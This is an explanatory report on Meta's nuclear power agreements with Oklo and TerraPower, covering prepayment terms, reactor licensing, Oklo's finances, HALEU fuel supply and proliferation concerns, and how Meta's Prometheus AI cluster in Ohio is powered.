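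Suppose, hypothetically, that Meta paid $100 million and received a credit of $10 for each megawatt-hour. One Aurora at a capacity factor of 90 percent would produce about 591,000 MWh a year, so Meta would get back $5.9 million a year and recover its money in 17 years. With five Auroras, it would need less than three and a half years. Meta would also want some return for waiting. At 8 percent interest, $100 million paid in 2026 would have to be worth $147 million by 2031.

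| Term | What Oklo has disclosed | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The prepayment is binding | The total, and how much Meta has paid so far |
| Use | Fuel and first-phase development | How much goes to each |
| Timing | Signed on 5 January 2026 | Which dates or milestones trigger payments |
| Capacity | Meta has a reservation | How many megawatts it covers and for how long |
| Price | Nothing | The price of power and the value of Meta's credit |
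| Cancellation | Oklo is not bound to build | Whether Meta would get its money back |

The refund terms matter most to Meta. If Oklo bought fuel with Meta's money and then abandoned the campus, Meta might have a claim on the fuel, on Oklo's cash, or on neither. Other reactors could use the fuel, so it would keep some value. Money spent on soil tests and engineering for Pike County would be much harder to recover.

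Oklo's accounts hint that it had not received a large advance payment from Meta by the end of the third quarter of 2026. A customer's advance payment for power would normally count as cash from operations. In the first half of the year, Oklo lost $81.6 million, of which $29.9 million was stock-based pay that used no cash. Other changes reduced its cash by a further $13.8 million, according to its *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). A large payment from Meta should have made those other changes add cash instead. In the third quarter, operations used about $45 million, slightly more than the quarter's loss.

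So Meta had probably paid Oklo little by the end of September, unless Oklo passed the money directly to suppliers or recorded it elsewhere in its accounts. Larger payments may have begun with the fuel contracts Oklo signed in November.

The agreement is still firmer than most of Oklo's other deals, such as its nonbinding letters of intent with the data center company Equinix, the oil producer Diamondback Energy and Prometheus Hyperscale, a data center developer unrelated to Meta's Prometheus. But in the same annual report, Oklo listed Meta among "prospective customers", and it has not announced a separate PPA for the Ohio power.

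### How the Aurora changed

The Aurora that Oklo is building in Idaho is a fast reactor with metal fuel and liquid sodium coolant, like TerraPower's Natrium. Its heat boils water, and the steam drives an ordinary turbine. In November 2025, Oklo signed a binding contract with Siemens Energy for the Idaho plant's turbine and generator, and it may use the same equipment in Ohio. Oklo says it can get about 70 percent of the plant's components from suppliers that serve other industries, which should make them cheaper than parts made specially for nuclear plants.

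Some coverage, including World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear*, still describes the original Aurora design instead of the current one. The original used *heat pipes* to carry heat away from the fuel without pumps. These are sealed tubes in which a liquid metal evaporates at the hot end and condenses at the cool end. The heat then went to a generating system that used high-pressure carbon dioxide instead of steam.

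According to Nuclear News, Oklo began talking to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission about a 1.5 MW version of its reactor in 2016. In 2023, it agreed with the Southern Ohio Diversification Initiative to put two 15 MW units near the Portsmouth plant. The campus for Meta would have 40 times the total capacity planned in 2023.

| Version | Capacity per unit | Units needed for 1,200 MW |
|---|---|---|
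| Original design, rejected by the NRC in 2022 | 1.5 MW | 800 |
| Earlier plan for southern Ohio, 2023 | 15 MW | 80 |
| Current design, under construction in Idaho | 75 MW | 16 |
| Possible larger version | 100 MW | 12 |

The larger size makes commercial sense, because every reactor needs operators and safety reviews however little power it produces. But at that size, Oklo can't reuse the safety case for the original 1.5 MW Aurora, which would have produced about 4 MW of heat. If the 75 MW version turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity, it will produce about 190 MW of heat. Just after shutdown, the plant would still have to remove around 11 MW of heat, compared with a quarter of a megawatt for the original. It would also contain far more radioactive material.

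The change also helped Oklo by bringing the Aurora much closer to EBR-II, the experimental reactor that Natrium also draws on. The earlier heat-pipe design had no comparable operating record. An Aurora would produce about three times EBR-II's 62.5 MW of heat, a smaller increase than TerraPower's.

### Why did the NRC reject the first application?

In March 2020, Oklo applied to the NRC for a *combined license*, which allows a company to build and operate a reactor. The NRC denied the application in January 2022, saying that Oklo had repeatedly failed to provide enough information about possible accidents and about which systems and components the plant would rely on for safety. The NRC concluded that it could not finish its review without that information, but made no finding that the reactor was dangerous. It left Oklo free to apply again.

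Oklo has been preparing a new application for the larger design. In July 2025, NRC staff completed an early check of the sections on the Idaho site and the environment, and Oklo reported that the staff found no significant gaps. The result is encouraging, but those sections don't contain the accident analysis, which was one of the main problems in 2022.

The NRC made a more useful decision in the spring of 2026, when it approved the *principal design criteria* for the Idaho Aurora. These are the basic requirements the design must meet, such as shutting down reliably and cooling the fuel afterward. Oklo and the NRC now agree on the standards, but Oklo still has to prove that its design meets them.

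### How DOE is authorizing the Idaho plant

For its first Aurora, Oklo has taken another route. DOE chose the Idaho plant for its Reactor Pilot Program in August 2025, which allows Oklo to build and start the reactor with DOE's authorization instead of an NRC license. Oklo describes the process as having five steps:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Agreement on the approach to safety | Approved in early 2026 |
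| Preliminary safety analysis | Approved by August 2026 |
| Final safety analysis | Oklo does not expect to move it forward until 2028 |
| Review of the plant's readiness | To come |
| Permission to start | To come |

Oklo intends to move the Idaho plant to NRC oversight eventually, but the timing depends partly on how the plant runs. Data from a working Aurora would strengthen any later application to the NRC. Oklo won't have much of that data before it needs to apply for the Ohio project, which is a difficulty for Meta.

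### What does the Ohio campus need from the NRC?

The Ohio plants would be ordinary commercial reactors, and Oklo plans to license them through the NRC. POWER Magazine reported that Oklo was developing its new combined license application as a reference design it could reuse at sites like Pike County. The NRC would also have to review matters specific to the site, including earthquake and flood risks, environmental effects, and security and emergency plans, and give the public a chance to request a hearing. After approving one Aurora, the NRC could focus on what was different about the next.

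As of 5 December 2026, Oklo does not appear to have applied for a license for Pike County. An executive order from May 2025 directs the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. If Oklo applied in January 2027 and the NRC met that deadline, Oklo would have its license in mid-2028. If construction then took three years, the first reactor would start in mid-2031. To start it by the end of 2030, Oklo would have to build it in about two and a half years, faster than it expects to build the one in Idaho. Oklo can do some site work before it has a license, which would save a little time.

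New NRC rules for small reactors, known as Part 57, could shorten the process. The NRC was aiming to finish them around the end of 2026. Oklo discussed the rules with investors in May, and StatementDog's Chinese-language summary of the first-quarter call listed their timing and details as uncertain. It is not yet clear how much they would help a campus of 16 reactors.

### Has work begun in Pike County?

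In January, Oklo said that pre-construction and *site characterization*, which includes studying the soil and groundwater, would begin in 2026. In August, an investor website listed pre-construction as beginning in 2027 and groundbreaking in 2028, but Oklo does not appear to have announced either date. Oklo's annual report in March included "initiating" site preparation in Pike County among its plans, and its *Company Overview*, a fact sheet from the spring, still gave 2026 as the start of the first phase of site development and pre-construction.

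More recent statements describe mostly planning. As of November, Oklo's web page for the project, *Powering Ohio's clean energy future*, said the company was advancing "site diligence, infrastructure planning, permitting preparation, and community engagement". This work fits a loose definition of pre-construction, so Oklo may have kept to its January plan without much earthwork. The website's date for groundbreaking is plausible either way, since Oklo is unlikely to have an NRC license before 2028.

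By August, Oklo had signed a memorandum of understanding with Kiewit, the construction company leading the work in Idaho, to help plan the first phase in Ohio. Using the same company at both sites should help Oklo avoid repeating mistakes. Such a memorandum is usually an agreement to plan together, and Oklo has not announced a construction contract for the campus.

The campus also needs a grid connection, and Oklo is working on a revised plan for one with PJM and AEP, the local utility. AlphaSense reported in November that PJM was considering 900 MW of Oklo's projects in its 2026 study of new power plants. That equals the capacity of 12 Auroras, but some of it could be for other sites or other kinds of generation.

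On 3 August, PJM removed what is probably a separate Oklo project from its study. The 750 MW proposal combined 300 MW of gas, 300 MW of fuel cells and 150 MW of nuclear power. PJM found that the plant had not passed a test of its stability during a disturbance on the grid. Oklo's *Emergency Complaint, Request for Fast Track Processing* (2026), filed with federal energy regulators, argued that PJM had applied the wrong test and had posted its concerns online without emailing them. Oklo expected the decision to delay the project by at least 14 months. The company kept the location confidential, but the correspondence involves the utility Dominion, not AEP, which suggests that the project is not the one in Pike County. A similar delay there would make a 2030 start very unlikely.

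### Progress in Idaho and Texas

The expected start of the Idaho Aurora has slipped during the year. In January, Oklo was aiming for late 2027 or early 2028. By March, it was calling 2028 an "ambitious target", and in November it gave a range of 2028 to 2029. By August, workers had nearly finished digging the hole for the reactor, and by November they had moved on to structural steel and reinforcing bars.

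Oklo expects the first Aurora to cost more than later ones, partly because it will have extra equipment for testing fuel and reactor cores. The tests are meant to help Oklo cut costs and improve operations. But if the plant starts in 2029, Oklo will have to order equipment for the first Ohio units, and probably begin building them, before it has many test results.

Oklo has one reactor running, a small test reactor in Texas called Groves. It achieved its first self-sustaining chain reaction in early August, about a month after Oklo's target of 4 July and less than a year after Oklo broke ground. Oklo spent about $65 million on construction and $10 million on fuel. DOE cleared the reactor for unrestricted operation on 11 November.

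Jacob DeWitte, Oklo's chief executive, told investors in August that Groves had "validated the execution engine" behind the company's other projects. Finishing any reactor that quickly is impressive, and Oklo now has people who have taken one through construction, federal safety reviews and startup. But Groves is meant to develop production of isotopes, materials used in medicine and industry, and it runs at low power on commercially available fuel. Because it is cooled by water and generates no electricity, it can't show whether Aurora's sodium systems will work or what an Aurora will cost.

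### Can Oklo pay for the campus?

Oklo plans to build, own and operate its reactors and sell only their power. It would keep the profits if they ran well, but it would also cover any construction cost overruns. Oklo has to raise much more of the money itself than TerraPower and other reactor developers, which often look for a utility to own the plant.

Oklo has no power to sell, but it has plenty of cash. Prior (2026), in *Oklo (NYSE: OKLO) Secures DOE Clearance And Fuel Deal*, reported that the company had raised $2.3 billion by selling shares in the first nine months of the year.

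| Oklo's finances | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and marketable securities, 30 September 2026 | $3.1 billion |
| Net loss, first nine months | $123.3 million |
| Cash used in operations, first nine months | $110.9 million |
| Spending on plants, equipment and other property, first nine months | $280.9 million |
| Expected use of cash in operations, whole year | $120 million to $150 million |
| Expected spending on property, whole year | $400 million to $500 million |

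Oklo lost $41.75 million in the third quarter, up from $29.72 million a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *Oklo Inc. Q3 Loss Climbs* (2026). In August, Oklo raised both of its spending forecasts for the year. Its chief financial officer, Craig Bealmear, described the increases as a deliberate choice to bring work forward. He said they also reflected some first-of-a-kind costs in Idaho that Oklo had expensed, and a purchase of fuel for future isotope projects.

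Scott (2026), in *Oklo (NYSE: OKLO) Faces A $6.3 Billion Funding Gap*, cited analysts' projection that Oklo would use about $6.3 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030. The headline overstates the gap because that figure is Oklo's total projected spending, before subtracting the money it already has. Oklo had spent about $0.4 billion of that total by the end of September. Subtracting its $3.1 billion of cash and securities from the remaining $5.9 billion leaves a gap of about $2.8 billion.

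The whole Ohio campus would probably cost more than that projection covers. Oklo has not published an estimate, but 1,200 MW would cost $6 billion at $5,000 per kilowatt, which is close to what Constellation is paying for uprates, and $12 billion at $10,000 per kilowatt, which is less than the new Vogtle reactors in Georgia cost. Oklo would have to borrow, sell more shares or bring in partners, and lenders would want a firm contract with Meta for the power.

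Selling shares has become a less attractive way for Oklo to raise money. In December 2025, it raised $300 million by selling 3.4 million shares at an average of $88.29. The *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* lists a share price of about $27, at which Oklo would have to sell about 11 million shares to raise the same amount. By mid-November, according to Prior, the stock market valued the company at only 1.17 times the net assets on its books, so investors were paying little for reactors it has yet to build.

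### Local support and objections

SODI has supported Oklo's plans since at least 2023. Its general counsel, Kevin Shoemaker, said the Meta project could help bring new life to the community as well as the site. Oklo expects more than 700 skilled construction jobs in each phase and has told residents that the campus will provide steady tax revenue for schools and emergency services. The jobs and revenue are strong attractions for a rural county that lost a major employer when the enrichment plant closed.

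The old plant also left contamination and distrust. In 2019, the school district closed Zahn's Corner Middle School, near the site, after researchers reported traces of enriched uranium in the building. DOE said the radioactive material it had detected in the area was well below harmful levels, but many parents were not reassured. Some residents and antinuclear groups have opposed new nuclear work around Portsmouth for years.

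Opponents will be able to formally challenge the Aurora campus once Oklo applies for a license. In its annual report, Oklo warned investors that people who intervene in NRC proceedings could delay its plans.

### Oklo's ties to Sam Altman and Chris Wright

Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, chaired Oklo's board from 2015 until April 2025. Oklo went public in May 2024 by merging with AltC, a company Altman had helped set up to buy a private business. Meta is therefore financing a power company that the head of one of its main AI rivals helped build. Altman left the board before the Meta deal, and there is no sign that he took part in it.

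The connection with Wright raises a more serious question, because his department is authorizing Oklo's first Aurora. Wright left Oklo's board in February 2025, when he became energy secretary. Six months later, DOE chose 11 projects for its Reactor Pilot Program, including three from Oklo and its isotope subsidiary. Sherwood News' *Nuke start up Oklo reports disappointing Q3 results* quoted a Financial Times article on DOE's support for Oklo, which included places in two DOE programs and a commitment to supply scarce fuel. Bank of America analysts believed the relationship had given Oklo an edge over its rivals.

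None of this is evidence that Wright intervened on Oklo's behalf. DOE has supported many reactor developers, including TerraPower, and it awarded Oklo fuel and a site in Idaho years before Wright took office. But Oklo depends on the department for its first fuel and for permission to start its first Aurora, so it could lose an advantage if a later energy secretary were less supportive. The NRC will have to decide separately on the Ohio project.

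## Where will the new reactors' fuel come from?

American companies have made fuel for reactors like Perry for decades, but nobody in the country can yet make large quantities of fuel for Natrium or Aurora. Both designs need HALEU, and the only American plant that produces it would need more than 16 years at its present rate to supply the first core of one Natrium reactor. Oklo has ordered fuel from an expansion of that plant, with Meta's backing. TerraPower is relying heavily on a South African plant that does not exist yet.

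### What enrichment does

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which can't sustain a chain reaction. To raise the share of uranium-235, an enrichment plant feeds a gas called uranium hexafluoride into *centrifuges*, which are tall, fast-spinning cylinders. Molecules containing uranium-238 are slightly heavier and drift toward the wall, which leaves the gas near the center slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge raises the share only slightly, so operators link many into a *cascade*.

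Fast reactors need fuel with a higher concentration of uranium-235 than the 5 percent or less used in conventional reactors. A small core needs even richer fuel because a larger share of its neutrons escapes through the surface. Centrus, the American company that will supply Oklo, makes high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) containing up to 19.75 percent uranium-235.

Richer fuel takes much more uranium and much more work:

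natural uranium per kg of product = (product − waste) ÷ (natural − waste)

Enrichment levels are percentages of uranium-235. If an enrichment plant leaves 0.25 percent in its waste, a kilogram of ordinary 5 percent fuel takes about 10 kg of natural uranium, and a kilogram of 19.75 percent HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium) takes about 42 kg. The industry measures enrichment work in *separative work units*. By the standard formula, the kilogram of HALEU takes 41 units, compared with 8 for the ordinary fuel.

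About four-fifths of the enrichment work needed to make HALEU goes into reaching 5 percent uranium-235. An ordinary enrichment plant can therefore do most of the work before a HALEU plant finishes it. Nuclear News' *DOE contract boosts Centrus's HALEU goals as Urenco continues LEU expansion* (2026) notes that the additional low-enriched uranium from Urenco's growing New Mexico plant could serve as feedstock for HALEU.

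### Where American supply is thin

| Step | What happens | Capacity in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | Companies extract uranium from ore | Small; power companies import nearly all their uranium |
| Conversion | A chemical plant turns it into uranium hexafluoride | One plant, in Metropolis, Illinois |
| Enrichment | Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 | One commercial plant for ordinary fuel; 16 centrifuges for HALEU |
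| Deconversion | A chemical plant turns the enriched gas into metal or oxide | No commercial service for HALEU |
| Fabrication | A factory makes the metal into fuel rods | Plants for Natrium and Aurora fuel in development |

Deconversion, like enrichment, could delay the reactors. In October 2024, DOE named six companies to provide it, according to NAM's *DOE Allocates HALEU to 5 Advanced Reactor Developers*. In 2026, Centrus's chief executive, Amir Vexler, still said the capability "does not exist commercially", according to Power Magazine's *Centrus Signs $900M DOE Contract*. Centrus and Oklo are exploring a joint venture to build a deconversion facility next to the enrichment plant. Without it, HALEU enriched a short distance from Oklo's Ohio site would have to be shipped elsewhere for processing and returned as fuel.

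### How Russia became the main supplier

Russia inherited a large centrifuge industry from the Soviet Union. Between 1993 and 2013, it diluted 500 tonnes of weapons uranium and sold the result to the United States as reactor fuel. This gave American power companies a cheap supply. The old American enrichment plants, which used far more electricity than centrifuges, struggled to compete, and the last one closed in 2013.

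Russia also used richer fuel in its own fast reactors, such as the BN-600. Western companies had too few potential customers to justify building a HALEU plant. That left TENEX, part of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, as the only commercial supplier, although Power Magazine noted that China could also produce HALEU at scale.

TerraPower gave up on Russian fuel after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its chief executive, Chris Levesque, cited "business reasons and public acceptance reasons" for the decision in *160 Days to Fission*, a Power Magazine article that TerraPower sponsored.

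Congress then banned imports of Russian uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, which includes HALEU. The ban took effect in August 2024 and runs through 2040. DOE can grant waivers where a reactor or an American nuclear company has no workable alternative, or where it finds an import to be in the national interest. The law caps waiver imports at roughly 460 to 480 tonnes a year and ends all waivers by January 2028.

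Centrus itself resells Russian uranium to American power companies, and it announced that it had obtained waivers for its 2026 and 2027 deliveries (Centrus Energy, 2025). The waivers give operators of existing reactors time to find other suppliers, but they will expire before Oklo or TerraPower needs fuel for Meta's reactors.

### From Meta's prepayment to new centrifuges

On 12 November 2026, Oklo and Centrus announced several binding contracts for HALEU, which replaced a letter of intent from June. Centrus is due to start deliveries in 2029 from its plant at Piketon, in the same county as Oklo's planned campus. Oklo said the contracts would supply enough fuel for up to five Auroras for "multiple years", but neither company disclosed the tonnage or price.

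Oklo will pay Centrus partly in advance, and Meta's prepayment for electricity supports the purchase. Centrus will use Oklo's money to help pay for new centrifuges, which it makes in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and installs at Piketon. Meta is therefore helping to finance a fuel plant, and it will get electricity from Oklo only if both that plant and Oklo's power plant succeed.

Vexler told analysts in May that large data center companies were pushing "faster and stronger" to secure fuel before their projects reached a final investment decision. Lenders are unlikely to finance a reactor that might have no fuel when it is finished, so an early fuel order makes the rest of the Ohio project easier to fund.

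Meta's money is probably a modest part of the total. Centrus had $1.9 billion in cash at the end of March and has since signed a $900 million contract with DOE. Other reactor developers are also paying in advance, including X-energy (Nuclear News, *Centrus, X-energy sign enrichment contract as TRISO-X expands TX-1 campus*, 2026) and Antares (World Nuclear News, *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract*, 2026).

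Centrus's order book is weak evidence of what Oklo's contracts are worth. On 5 November, Centrus reported $5.4 billion of conditional sales commitments, including $5.1 billion already under definitive agreements (Hupp, 2026, *What Centrus Energy (LEU) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Oklo's announcement a week later gave the same total. If the remaining $0.3 billion included Oklo's letter of intent, the contracts are worth at most that much. But the companies may have signed before 5 November, or Centrus may not have updated the total.

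### Five reactors' fuel for a campus of 16

Five Auroras would produce 375 MW, less than a third of the 1,200 MW planned for Ohio. Oklo says the contracts cover the first phase of the Ohio campus, so that phase is presumably five reactors at most. Oklo also plans to use some of the fuel for Auroras elsewhere and to refuel its Idaho plant later. At least 11 of the 16 reactors planned for Ohio therefore have no announced fuel supply.

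Centrus has little to sell before 2029. Its 16 centrifuges at Piketon produce 900 kg of enriched uranium hexafluoride a year. If that is the weight of the whole compound, only about 610 kg is uranium. Centrus reported in July that it had made more than 1,900 kg since production began in 2023. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Centrus finalizes HALEU contract with the Department of Energy* (2026) questioned whether the company had produced the second 1,000 kg. But Centrus said it had finished the last 900 kg in mid-June, which makes the total credible.

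The plant has moved from government work to commercial production, though Vexler has not named the customer. Centrus plans to build enough capacity for 12 tonnes of HALEU a year, twice its earlier goal, and expects the first of that capacity by 2029. It had completed one new centrifuge by early November. The DOE contract gives Centrus until March 2032 to install the required capacity and deliver a single tonne, so it could meet that deadline and still be years late for Oklo.

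HALEU may not be Centrus's priority. Vexler said the company remains focused mainly on ordinary fuel for existing reactors, which accounts for most of its enrichment orders. He had not seen enough early demand from reactor developers to change its plans for adding capacity.

### How much HALEU would Meta's reactors need?

*ASP Isotopes to provide HALEU to TerraPower* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2024) cites an estimate by Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists that a Natrium needs about 15 to 20 tonnes of HALEU to start and 3.6 tonnes a year after that. Oklo does not appear to have published a comparable figure for Aurora, so the table scales Lyman's numbers by heat output, taking 190 MW for an Aurora and 840 MW for a Natrium. Aurora could need more than the table shows, because small cores tend to need more fuel per unit of power.

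| Reactors | HALEU to start (tonnes) | HALEU per year afterward (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| One Aurora | 3.4 to 4.5 | 0.8 |
| Five Auroras | 17 to 23 | 4 |
| All 16 Auroras in Ohio | 54 to 72 | 13 |
| One Natrium | 15 to 20 | 3.6 |
| First two Natriums for Meta | 30 to 40 | 7 |
| All eight Natriums for Meta | 120 to 160 | 29 |
| **All 24 reactors** | **174 to 232** | **42** |

Centrus's planned output of 12 tonnes a year would fall slightly short of what the finished Ohio campus needs to keep running, even if Oklo were the only customer. The initial fuel for five Auroras would take roughly a year and a half to two years of that output. The first reactor alone needs several tonnes, which Oklo must turn into metal fuel and load by the end of 2030. If deliveries begin late in 2029, Oklo will have about a year to receive the material, make the fuel and load it.

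The fuel will also be expensive. DOE has options to buy HALEU from Centrus at $17 million per tonne. At that price, a Natrium's starting fuel would cost $255 million to $340 million. Refueling would cost about $61 million a year, or $22 per megawatt-hour at a 90 percent capacity factor, not counting the cost of making the HALEU into metal rods. Fuel for existing American reactors costs around $5 or $6 per megawatt-hour. Commercial HALEU prices may differ, and larger plants should bring them down. Oklo and TerraPower need lower prices to sell cheap power.

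### What has TerraPower secured?

TerraPower first needs a core for Kemmerer, its Wyoming plant, by 2030. In April 2025, DOE conditionally selected the company as one of five developers to receive HALEU from government stocks, according to ANS's *Kairos Power finalizes contract on HALEU for Hermes*. DOE planned to release a total of 21 tonnes by June 2026, about enough to start one Natrium reactor, but 15 companies had asked for a share. ANS's *NASA and Radiant selected to receive HALEU* reported that DOE has since added more recipients, most recently NASA in July. Kairos has finalized its contract, but TerraPower does not appear to have announced one, and its share is unlikely to fill a core.

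TerraPower is counting on much larger amounts of HALEU from ASP Isotopes, which is developing an enrichment plant at Pelindaba in South Africa. TerraPower agreed to lend it part of the money to build the plant. ANS's *TerraPower and ASP Isotopes agree on loan and HALEU supply terms* describes one supply agreement for Kemmerer's first core and another for up to 150 tonnes from 2028 through 2037.

At an average of 15 tonnes a year, the plant would produce 60 tonnes of fuel by the end of 2031. That is just enough to start Kemmerer and Meta's first two Natriums if each needs the amount at the top of Lyman's range. A two-year delay would halve the output, leaving too little to start all three reactors.

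A delay looks likely. As of October 2026, a joint venture between ASP Isotopes' subsidiary and South Africa's state nuclear company had yet to build its test bench or commercial plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint venture to produce HALEU in South Africa* (2026). Two years earlier, the International Panel on Fissile Materials had warned that ASP Isotopes had never produced HALEU in such quantities and noted that South Africa had no nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Such agreements mainly govern American exports, so the lack of one may not block fuel imports, but it could limit the technical help American companies can give. Levesque said in January that TerraPower had done "serious technical due diligence" and that ASP Isotopes would meet its schedule.

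TerraPower has made more visible progress on the later steps. Power Magazine reported that the French company Framatome had produced TerraPower's first uranium metal "pucks" at a pilot line in Richland, Washington, by November 2025. The pilot uses natural or depleted uranium, so Framatome still has to show that the process works with HALEU at full scale. Global Nuclear Fuel, a subsidiary of GE Vernova's reactor business, is to make the finished fuel in Wilmington, North Carolina. Levesque said TerraPower would have to expand its manufacturing capacity as it built more reactors.

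TerraPower has not announced a fuel agreement specifically for Meta's units. It signed a memorandum of understanding with Centrus in 2023, but has not announced a firm order like Oklo's. It could also turn to Urenco or to General Matter, an American company that received $900 million from DOE to develop HALEU production. *Blykalla Secures World's First HALEU Enrichment Contract for a Commercial Lead-Cooled Reactor* (Patel, 2026) reports that Urenco plans to open a HALEU plant in England in 2031. That would be late for two reactors due to start in 2032, because the enriched uranium gas must still be made into metal fuel.

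### Can old fuel fill the gap?

Oklo's first Aurora avoids the enrichment problem. According to World Nuclear News, DOE has given Oklo access to uranium recovered from the used fuel of EBR-II, an old experimental reactor in Idaho. Oklo plans to make this uranium into new fuel at a plant at Idaho National Laboratory. The stock is limited, though, and the allocation is for the Aurora in Idaho.

Surplus government plutonium could supply more fuel. Oklo told investors in November 2025 that 20 tonnes of it could make 180 tonnes of Aurora fuel, according to Statementdog's *Oklo Inc (OKLO) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the call. Fuel with about 11 percent plutonium would perform like HALEU enriched to 19 percent. By the estimate in the table, 180 tonnes would start at least 40 Auroras. Oklo said existing facilities could handle the early work, but larger-scale production might need an NRC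 license.

Oklo also wants to recycle used fuel from conventional reactors, which still contains most of its original uranium and some plutonium. It plans to open a recycling plant in Tennessee in the early 2030s. The United States has no commercial plant of this kind, so recycled fuel is more likely to help with later refueling than with starting the first reactors in Ohio.

### Is HALEU a weapons risk?

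Governments have long treated 20 percent enrichment as the line between low-enriched uranium and material suitable for bombs. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Scott Kemp, Lyman and three colleagues argued that this line is too high for the amounts new reactors will use. They concluded that a country or group could make a practical weapon directly from 19.75 percent HALEU, with less material than a single Aurora would need to start. They urged the United States to consider a lower limit, perhaps 10 or 12 percent.

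HALEU also needs less further enrichment than conventional reactor fuel to become weapons-grade. By the formula used above, about 72 percent of the work of reaching 90 percent enrichment is complete at 5 percent, and about 91 percent at 19.75 percent.

Supporters of HALEU reply that no country is known to have built a bomb from uranium enriched to less than 20 percent. Such a weapon would be large and heavy, and stealing tonnes of guarded reactor fuel would be very difficult. The NRC already requires stronger security for large amounts of HALEU than for ordinary fuel.

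For reactors in Ohio, the reply is fairly persuasive. The United States already has nuclear weapons, so the danger is theft, which guards and careful accounting can make very unlikely. Lyman and his colleagues have a stronger case about exports, because a government that owned several tonnes of HALEU could divert it to weapons. A lower enrichment limit would also affect Meta's projects, because Oklo and TerraPower would have to redesign their cores.

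## What will power the Prometheus data center?

By late 2026, Prometheus was running partly on electricity from the Ohio grid and partly on electricity that a pipeline company generates from gas next to Meta's buildings. Meta's nuclear contracts changed neither supply. If Meta finishes the cluster as planned, about 45 percent of its computing equipment will depend on gas plants with no grid connection, so that equipment can't receive power from Perry or any other reactor.

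### How much of Prometheus is running?

Meta broke ground on its first data center in New Albany, a suburb of Columbus, in 2017. As recently as 2024 the site handled ordinary web traffic, according to *Inside Prometheus*, an article on Meta's engineering blog (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026). Meta has since filled it with hundreds of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, and linked them to work as one machine. The first phase is complete, and Meta used it to train its Muse models. Meta plans to have about 1 million GPUs there.

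To build quickly, Meta has combined its own data centers with buildings leased from other companies and long rows of weatherproof tents. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported that the tents have prefabricated power and cooling equipment but no backup diesel generators. Meta gave up some protection against power failures to build faster, even though the chips cost about $60,000 each, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*.

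*Meta Prometheus*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of the cluster's power, drawing on satellite images, permits and drone video. Epoch AI estimated that 471 MW of computing equipment was running on 31 August 2026. In early October, it expected that figure to reach 676 MW by the end of November and 1,022 MW in the third quarter of 2028. The table divides the planned total by building and gives each part's likely source of electricity.

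| Part of Prometheus | Computing equipment (MW) | Likely supply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings 1 to 6, owned and leased | 368 | Grid | Running by January 2026 |
| First 12 tents | 308 | Socrates South and North gas plants | Four running in August 2026; the rest expected by the end of November |
| Three buildings leased from Vantage | 192 | Probably the grid | Expected between January and July 2027 |
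| Last six tents | 154 | Socrates the Younger gas plant | Expected in 2028 |
| **Total** | **1,022** | | |

These figures leave out cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts a site's total power at about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, so Prometheus needed roughly 610 MW in August and could need 880 MW by the end of the year. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) promises "1-gigawatt of capacity" from the finished cluster without specifying whether that is total power or computing power alone. Prometheus's total power should pass 1 GW around April 2027, though Epoch AI originally forecast May 2026.

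### Why an AI cluster needs so much steady power

Training a large model can take weeks or months, and the chips run day and night because they are too expensive to leave idle, so a cluster's demand doesn't fall in the evening as an office building's does. Demand still varies somewhat. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* estimates that AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because of maintenance and idle time.

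Power demand can also change abruptly. During training, each chip works on its share of a calculation, exchanges results with the others and starts the next step. Chips generally use less power while they wait for data, and because they work in step, the whole cluster's demand can drop and recover within seconds.

Faults cause longer dips, because a problem with one computer can stop an entire training run. Lee and colleagues reported an interruption about every 47,000 GPU-hours while Meta was training its Muse Wonder models. On a run with 100,000 GPUs, a hypothetical size, that would mean one every 28 minutes:

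47,000 GPU-hours ÷ 100,000 GPUs = 0.47 hours

Meta has since improved the figure to more than 54,000 GPU-hours. A large grid like PJM's can absorb such swings fairly easily if the local equipment can handle them, but a small gas plant that supplies only a data center has to match every change itself, usually with batteries.

### Why can't Meta simply use the grid?

Central Ohio has too few power lines for all the data centers that companies want to build there. The region generates little electricity and imports much of what it uses over high-voltage lines. In March 2023, AEP Ohio, the local utility, stopped signing service agreements with new data centers in the area so it could study how much more load its system could carry.

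According to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*, data centers in central Ohio used about 100 MW in 2020 and 600 MW in 2024, and AEP Ohio expected 5,000 MW by 2030. More than 50 customers had asked about connecting a further 30,000 MW. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) compared those requests to three times New York City's peak demand.

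AEP Ohio worried that it would build expensive lines for data centers that never opened, leaving other customers to pay for the lines. In July 2025 the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), told the utility to lift its pause and introduce a special *tariff*, a published set of prices and conditions. PUCO (2025) said the tariff would protect other customers from paying for underused lines.

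Under the tariff, a new data center of more than 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, for up to 12 years, whether it uses the power or not. A data center that reserved 100 MW and used only 40 MW would still pay for 85 MW. The minimum payment phases in over four years. Data centers must also show that they can pay, and they owe a fee if they leave early.

Meta opposed these terms. Its local subsidiary, Sidecat, joined Amazon, Google and Microsoft in backing a rival proposal with more flexible conditions. PUCO rejected their appeal in September 2025 (Evans, 2025, *Ohio regulators turn down appeal, OK utility’s data center billing plan*).

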